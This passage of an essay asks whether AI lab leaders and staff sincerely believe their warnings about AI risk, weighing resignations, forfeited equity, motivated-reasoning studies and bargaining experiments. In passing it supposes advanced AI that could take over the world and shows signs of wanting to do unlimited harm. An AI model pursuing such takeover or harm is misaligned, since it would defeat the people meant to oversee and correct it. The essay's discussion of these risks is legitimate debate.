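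A limit on the speed of development could help or hurt the leading company, depending on how the limit worked. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, Anthropic would keep its place. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, rivals could catch up while Anthropic waited.

Karpf's most practical objection is that poorly paid evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and the evaluators might earn a fifth as much for similar work in the same office. Paying them as well as employees would probably require money from the people who fund the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and failed to stop its fraud. His objection is a good reason for someone else to choose and pay the evaluators,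 but it doesn't show that Amodei proposed them in bad faith.

Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2026), suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that companies could have another commercial motive for wanting to slow the race to build the largest models. Spending billions on that race may not be the best sales pitch. This explanation fits OpenAI, which has heavy operating losses, better than Anthropic, which made an operating profit in the spring of 2026. Even if a company would welcome the savings, its warnings about the danger could still be right.

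Other critics look at what the companies did after calling for restraint. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its models, though he wrote only six days after Amodei's essay, when it was early to expect one. Ten days later, rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, could point to new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic and to a biology laboratory that Anthropic was setting up. rahulxyz adds that the heads of these companies signed a statement on extinction in 2023 and have since done "approximately zero things" that resemble pacing.

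That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face. The essay's conclusion, that people should ignore whatever the labs say about risk, is also mistaken. If a tobacco company warned that smoking was deadly and kept selling cigarettes, we might think badly of it, but we would have no reason to think smoking was safe.

### What people gave up

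People can sign a statement they don't believe, but few people would give up a lot of money over a danger they thought was invented. As a made-up example, suppose half the employees at an AI lab fear a catastrophe and the other half don't. The last column gives the chance that an employee is afraid, given what they did.

| What the employee does | Chance if afraid | Chance if not afraid | Chance that the employee is afraid |
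| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs a public warning | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Quits and gives up shares | 5% | 0.5% | 91% |
| Doesn't quit | 95% | 99.5% | 49% |

Signing a statement about AI risk is weak evidence that an employee is frightened, because so many people who aren't frightened would sign it too. Quitting is much stronger evidence, even though only one in 20 frightened employees does it, because the others are ten times less likely to quit. Staying is almost no evidence of indifference, since nearly all employees stay whether or not they are frightened.

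Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a non-profit to warn about AI, which he thinks has about an 80% chance of killing everyone. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

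Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that employees had to stay for six months before they owned any of their shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", and the post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Some researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares.

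Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could have given him a motive to attack its main competitor. But he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and his OpenAI shares would probably lose value if his warning slowed the whole industry down. He also benefited by becoming famous. The timing is the most convincing evidence that he was sincere, because he could have posted the same warning two months later and kept the money.

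Someone who gives something up for a belief shows that they hold it sincerely, but the belief may still be wrong. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that people inside the company sometimes seemed to show "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help them justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some of Anthropic's staff may honestly believe that they have to race when they don't.

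### The people who stay

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon but kept his job. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. He said the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, which is the problem his own team works on. This is unlikely to be marketing, because it reflects poorly on his own part of the work. He lost no shares by writing it, but it was braver than signing a general statement about risk because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

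His decision to stay isn't strange, because people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether a frightened employee should quit. In the autumn of 2026 they argued over a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which worried staff resign and explain their reasons to journalists and governments. Alexander opposed relying on it and wanted to keep open another plan, in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can and use their lead to make it safe. An employee who believes in this plan has a reason to stay, however frightened they are.

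Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs a very good reason not to stop, and that public resignations obviously work. The attention Coxon received supports his point about resignations, though it is harder to say whether it changed what any company did. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as that of people who openly want to dominate the world with AI, since both groups believe they are the good guys and should therefore speed up. Buterin doesn't doubt that people in the labs are sincere, but he thinks that learning they are sincere and still building AI makes them seem to many outsiders like "some kind of death cult".

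Resignations also change what we can learn from the people who remain. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 20 of them think the work is too dangerous to continue. If 15 of those 20 quit and the lab replaces them with people who are happy to do the work, only five of the 100 will say it should stop. An outsider might conclude that the lab had become safer or that its staff had been reassured, even though nobody had changed their mind. Neither count includes the people who never applied because they thought the work was wrong.

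Former employees who speak out are not typical either, since the most worried people are the most likely to leave and say why. This is another reason to give a lot of weight to the survey of academics, who did not have to join or leave a lab to be included.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that by November 2026, many of the employees who had stayed no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

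We can't tell from two dozen people what share of several thousand employees agrees with them, and those who talk to a reporter are probably unhappier than most. But they had nothing obvious to gain. They were anonymous, so they got none of the fame that Coxon did, and any who owned shares in their company had a financial reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Sacrifices like these would make the companies' warnings more believable, but neither company said how much money or time it had lost.

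According to Mills's sources, both companies already have models far more powerful than any they sell. If they keep those models off the market because they can't make them safe, they will lose revenue that their investors expect, which would be much better evidence that they mean what they say than another essay. The evidence would be weaker if they still used the models internally to build the next ones. Staff were debating whether to do that, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

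## How sincere people can misjudge their own motives

Jacob Coxon suspected that some of his colleagues at Anthropic exaggerated the threat from OpenAI and China. If they did, they may not have been lying. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. It could explain why a billionaire would risk extinction, which greed can't. Someone who believed the danger was manageable, partly because the belief was convenient, could keep building in good faith.

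### Believing what one can justify

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. But wanting that conclusion affects which facts they look for. A student who wants to think she will do well at university remembers her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and may work out a theory about why her personality suits academic life. Her reasons are real, but she would probably have found different ones if she had wanted the opposite conclusion. She doesn't notice this, so she has what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity".

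People who want to believe something still need a plausible case for it, so they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. Motivated reasoning should therefore distort judgment most where the evidence is ambiguous, as it is on the risks of superintelligence.

Being clever may not keep people from misjudging their own motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the statistician Ronald Fisher in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fisher, who smoked, argued that the link between smoking and lung cancer did not prove that one caused the other, because some gene might cause both the cancer and a taste for tobacco. His statistical point was respectable, but cigarettes do cause lung cancer.

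The clearest example from an AI company is the 2017 "Honest Thoughts" email, in which Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the prospect of financial return had kept them from pushing harder on who would control AGI. The email fits Kunda's account well because they described the process themselves.

Musk is a less certain case. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him saying in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised it was happening whether or not he took part. He also said that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". If he wanted to be there either way, the claim that AI was inevitable may not be why he took part, though this is a guess from two remarks.

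Kunda also discusses the main objection to this line of research, which is that people in many experiments may have reached flattering conclusions only because those conclusions seemed likely given what they already believed. The same problem arises with Dario Amodei. He has thought since 2014 that AI would be the best way to speed up medicine, so he would probably take a favourable view of new evidence about its benefits even if he owned no shares. Outsiders who see only his conclusions can't tell whether they come from his prior beliefs or his financial interest, whereas an experimenter can separate the effects of belief and motive by giving people a motive at random.

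### The same accident from two sides

In a series of experiments that began in 1993, pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a real lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. One participant in each pair was randomly assigned to play the motorcyclist and the other to play the driver. Each privately guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and said what a fair settlement would be. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and both lost money for every five minutes that passed without an agreement.

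In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), participants playing a motorcyclist or a driver guessed how much a judge had awarded in their case, which was $30,560. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed almost twice as much, on average, as those playing the driver, although both sides knew they had the same pages.

A 1995 version tested when the bias begins. Some participants learned their role before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their guesses (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Among pairs who learned their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the rest. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later.

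Babcock and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. Before negotiating, they had roughly half of 98 business students write down the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 | 1 |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Warning people about the bias didn't work. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants who learned about it expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

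These effects may be smaller than they look. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and one statistical analysis favoured no effect at all. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. The bias is probably real, but the gap between 28% and 6% is not a reliable measure of its size. The result about listing weaknesses comes from only 49 pairs, and the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. However, Babcock and colleagues cite other studies in which thinking of counterarguments reduced overconfidence.

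Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias either. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only participants playing roles familiar from their own careers were too optimistic about the result.

An AI founder is in much the same position as a participant who learned their role first. Amodei had run Anthropic for nearly six years when he wrote that its track record "validates the overall strategy". The comparison is only suggestive, because he knows far more about Anthropic than any outsider and there is no judge's award to check his verdict against. But we should give his verdict less weight than the same verdict from someone who had the same facts and no stake in the company.

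### Sharing the blame and choosing the comparison

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards can do harm without feeling guilty, which he called moral disengagement. They keep their standards but think about their actions in a way that makes the standards seem not to apply. One way is diffusion of responsibility, in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody feels responsible for it. Another is advantageous comparison, in which people judge their actions against something worse.

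In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues asked students to punish other people's bad decisions with what the students believed were electric shocks. The students chose stronger shocks when the level would be an average of several students' choices than when each was solely responsible. Most later research has used questionnaires, and many studies have found that people who agree with excuses such as shared responsibility also tend to behave worse. The correlation has held up well, but it doesn't show that the excuses cause the behaviour, because people may also make them up afterwards.

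Hinton's "normal excuse", that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't, resembles diffusion of responsibility. He was talking about being replaced, not about sharing the blame, but the excuse could relieve guilt in a similar way. Tony Blair made the same argument in 2002, when he said that if Britain stopped selling arms, someone else would supply them. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes him and suggests that the argument appeals to people partly through wishful thinking, because they mostly use it when they have something to lose by doing the right thing. That no longer applied to Hinton, who had already left Google, and by calling the argument an excuse he showed that he no longer quite believed it.

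Advantageous comparison more closely matches the claim in *Claude's Constitution* that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to less careful developers. Anthropic looks good compared with a reckless lab, but it might not look good compared with no lab at all. Professional negotiators also choose comparisons that suit them. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side named nearby districts it considered comparable, and the unions tended to name ones that paid more.

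Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers with bridge engineers, who generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over 50 years. Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10–25%, which is at least 10,000 times the engineers' limit. He added that this left a 75–90% chance that everything would go fine.

They think people in AI have simply got used to numbers like these, as anaesthetists once did. For more than two decades, between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 patients died from anaesthesia, over a hundred times the later rate. Anaesthetists knew the figures, but these seemed good by the standards of medicine, so they saw each death as bad luck. Simple rules for monitoring patients eventually brought the rate down.

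A comparison can be right even if it suits the person making it. If other developers would build superintelligence anyway, a careful lab that declined to build it would leave the work to careless ones. The comparison with bridges is also selective, because an engineer who refuses to build an unsafe bridge doesn't have to worry that a competitor will build a worse one on the same site.

### The people who were persuaded

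Practising lawyers also tend to overestimate their own side's chances. But as Spamann (2024) notes, lawyers choose which side to work for, so their optimism doesn't show that the job changed their views. Someone who represents injured motorcyclists may always have sympathised with them. Working at an AI lab could likewise lead staff to believe in its strategy, but they may instead have joined because they already believed in it.

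Yudkowsky and Soares think the second explanation matters a great deal. They write that in 2015, people who said superintelligence would destroy the world, and that this was unacceptable, got puzzled looks. A few others thought alignment might be difficult in the way a rocket launch is, and "None of them founded OpenAI". The people who did start AI companies had convinced themselves that it would be all right. Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to many of these founders beforehand, but they are not neutral witnesses.

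Selection of this kind can mislead an industry even if nobody in it is biased. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that starting one more careful lab would actually raise the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Ten people have the means to start one. Each makes an honest, independent estimate of the effect, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of two points. Each then has a 31% chance of concluding that the lab would lower the risk, and there is a more than 97% chance that at least one of them will. Those who reach that conclusion estimate, on average, that the lab would lower the risk by 1.3 points.

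Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. A founder in this position could examine her motives carefully and find nothing wrong with them. She would do better to ask how many equally well-informed people considered starting a lab and decided against it.

### Two theories about the builders

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are driven more by optimism and by growing used to danger than by cold calculation. Enthusiasts have often died of their own mistakes. Max Valier, an Austrian who had built a rocket car and a rocket plane by 1929, died the next year when one of his experimental engines exploded.

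They also suspect that many people in AI don't feel what they say about extinction. Their main example is Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. They argue that nobody who was really picturing his friends' deaths would talk like that, and that Altman may have said it because it made him sound visionary and unworried. This is plausible, but one quip is very little evidence of what someone feels. Pachocki's account of the night he spent at the office trying to take in the prospect of superintelligence suggests that at least one senior person at OpenAI did try to imagine it.

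The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about AI risk for years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he remembers a dinner with colleagues who funded health programmes and felt the weight of deciding which children would live or die. He worked on much larger risks, and he writes that at that level "it's easy to lose emotional contact with the stakes".

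Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that AI researchers now often say they must build advanced AI before China does, although OpenAI's founders gave other reasons at the start. In 2015 Altman wanted to beat Google. People who keep a conclusion but change their reason for it may be rationalising. Here they may also be responding to events, since Chinese labs were much stronger competitors in 2025 than in 2015.

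Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, offers a broader theory in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), which he published two days after Amodei's call for pacing. In his view, evolution left people with a permanent conflict between looking after themselves and serving their group. Living among millions of strangers makes the conflict worse, because what is good for a person is only loosely related to what is good for society. To avoid the pain of failing at either, people tell themselves that they are managing both much better than they are. He therefore calls a person's account of their own motives "the story their self-model needs".

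Goertzel believes Amodei's worry is sincere but "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". He says the same is true, to some extent, of himself and his readers, and admits that he has given in to grandiosity more than once. His theory is a useful warning against dividing AI developers into honest people and frauds. But it would fit almost anything Amodei did, including saying nothing about slowing down, so we can't use it to work out how much of the essay came from worry and how much from self-interest.

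### Critics have motives too

Goertzel leads AGI projects. Shapira's list of topics for their interview, *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, includes Goertzel's case for accelerating AI, his forecast of AGI in 2029 and the economics of a digital token connected with his projects. Rules that slowed AI development might well hinder those projects. Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning about superintelligence, and he would find it hard to conclude now that it was safe.

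One reader of Carlsmith's essay cited an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something distorts a person's judgment more than owning shares does. The reader added that this applied to AI pessimists too, a point builders can fairly make about their critics. Builders can also say that an argument is as good as its premises and logic, whoever makes it. For example, Nvidia gains from selling chips to China, but anyone can check how far behind Chinese models are.

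This reply works less well for claims that outsiders can't check. When a lab's founder says the lab would be more careful than its competitors, the argument depends on the founder's own judgment, so it is reasonable to ask what might have distorted that judgment. The same is true when Yudkowsky and Soares report what AI leaders told them in private.

### What Amodei and Carlsmith wrote about themselves

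Some people at AI companies have tried to examine their own reasons in public. Amodei writes that once he understood the risks, he faced the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on how people build it. That is a good reason to build AI carefully, but it only partly answers whether he should build it. He was also writing years after the decision, which had since made him extremely rich, and people's memories of their reasons can change to fit how things turned out.

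People find it hard to judge their own sincerity, so it helps to ask practical questions about these statements. Does the writer say what would make them stop? Who decides whether that has happened? Has their reasoning ever led them to give something up? The table also includes Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic but was giving his personal opinion. His statement comes from an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's essay.

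| | What would make them stop | Who decides | Signs of reasoning against their own interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Anthropic comes to believe that safe AI is impossible | Anthropic | Says Anthropic has given up revenue and some of its lead; called for slower progress |
| Karnofsky | An AI could do unlimited harm and shows concrete signs of wanting to | Whoever runs the company | None in the interview |
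| Carlsmith | He concludes that the job is a mistake, or can't write as freely as he wants | Carlsmith | Published severe criticism of Anthropic before starting work there |

Amodei's condition depends on a belief rather than an event. If Kunda is right, this is a serious weakness, because a person who badly wants to continue will be slow to believe that continuing is hopeless and will probably find respectable reasons to wait. A condition that named a particular test result would be harder to argue away. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could report that things were going badly, but Amodei doesn't say that anyone outside the company could decide that his condition had been met.

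Karnofsky's condition is more concrete, but he rejects a fixed threshold. If an AI might be able to take over the world and nobody can tell whether it wants to, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. That is a sensible question, but a company that would rather not pause could easily conclude that pausing would achieve nothing.

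The direction in which people change their minds is also informative, because honest reasoning should sometimes lead them to conclusions that hurt their own interests. Amodei said on a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other companies' (rahulxyz quotes him). In 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, presented as better than GPT-4, and some people on an online forum were confused by the apparent change. A slightly better model isn't necessarily a much bigger one, so he may not have broken his word. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't. Both changes made it easier to compete. His call for pacing went in the other direction, which counts in his favour, though it would be stronger evidence if he had given an example of something Anthropic had lost by it.

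In his essay, Carlsmith says he thinks there is a double-digit chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify building superintelligence, so the only viable defence of building it is that someone else might do so instead. He adds that people make this defence badly, for example because they "want to be part of the action".

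He had published most of these views before he had a job at Anthropic to protect, which puts him closer to the participants who read the case before learning their role. His essay also resembles the exercise in which business students listed the weaknesses in their own case. But he still decided to join Anthropic despite his harsh conclusions about it. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but that his own work there might be worth doing even if it didn't. So concluding that the company does more harm than good would not be enough by itself to make him leave. He also wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice.

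One reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares in Anthropic. An employee there replied that owning shares hardly affected decisions about work: "I'm not sure I've literally ever thought about it". Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt the claim, and thought other pressures were much stronger, such as the prestige of the job and the wish not to hurt colleagues' feelings. The employee may be right, but participants in the bargaining experiments who learned about the bias also thought it affected only other people.

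Carlsmith acknowledged that the shares gave him a real conflict of interest, but wrote that they were worth enough money that he wouldn't turn them down casually. He wanted to give some of the money away, and he also cared about his own freedom and security and about helping his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and to consider giving them up once he knew more about his role. The 1995 experiment suggests that he would have judged the question better before he started the job.
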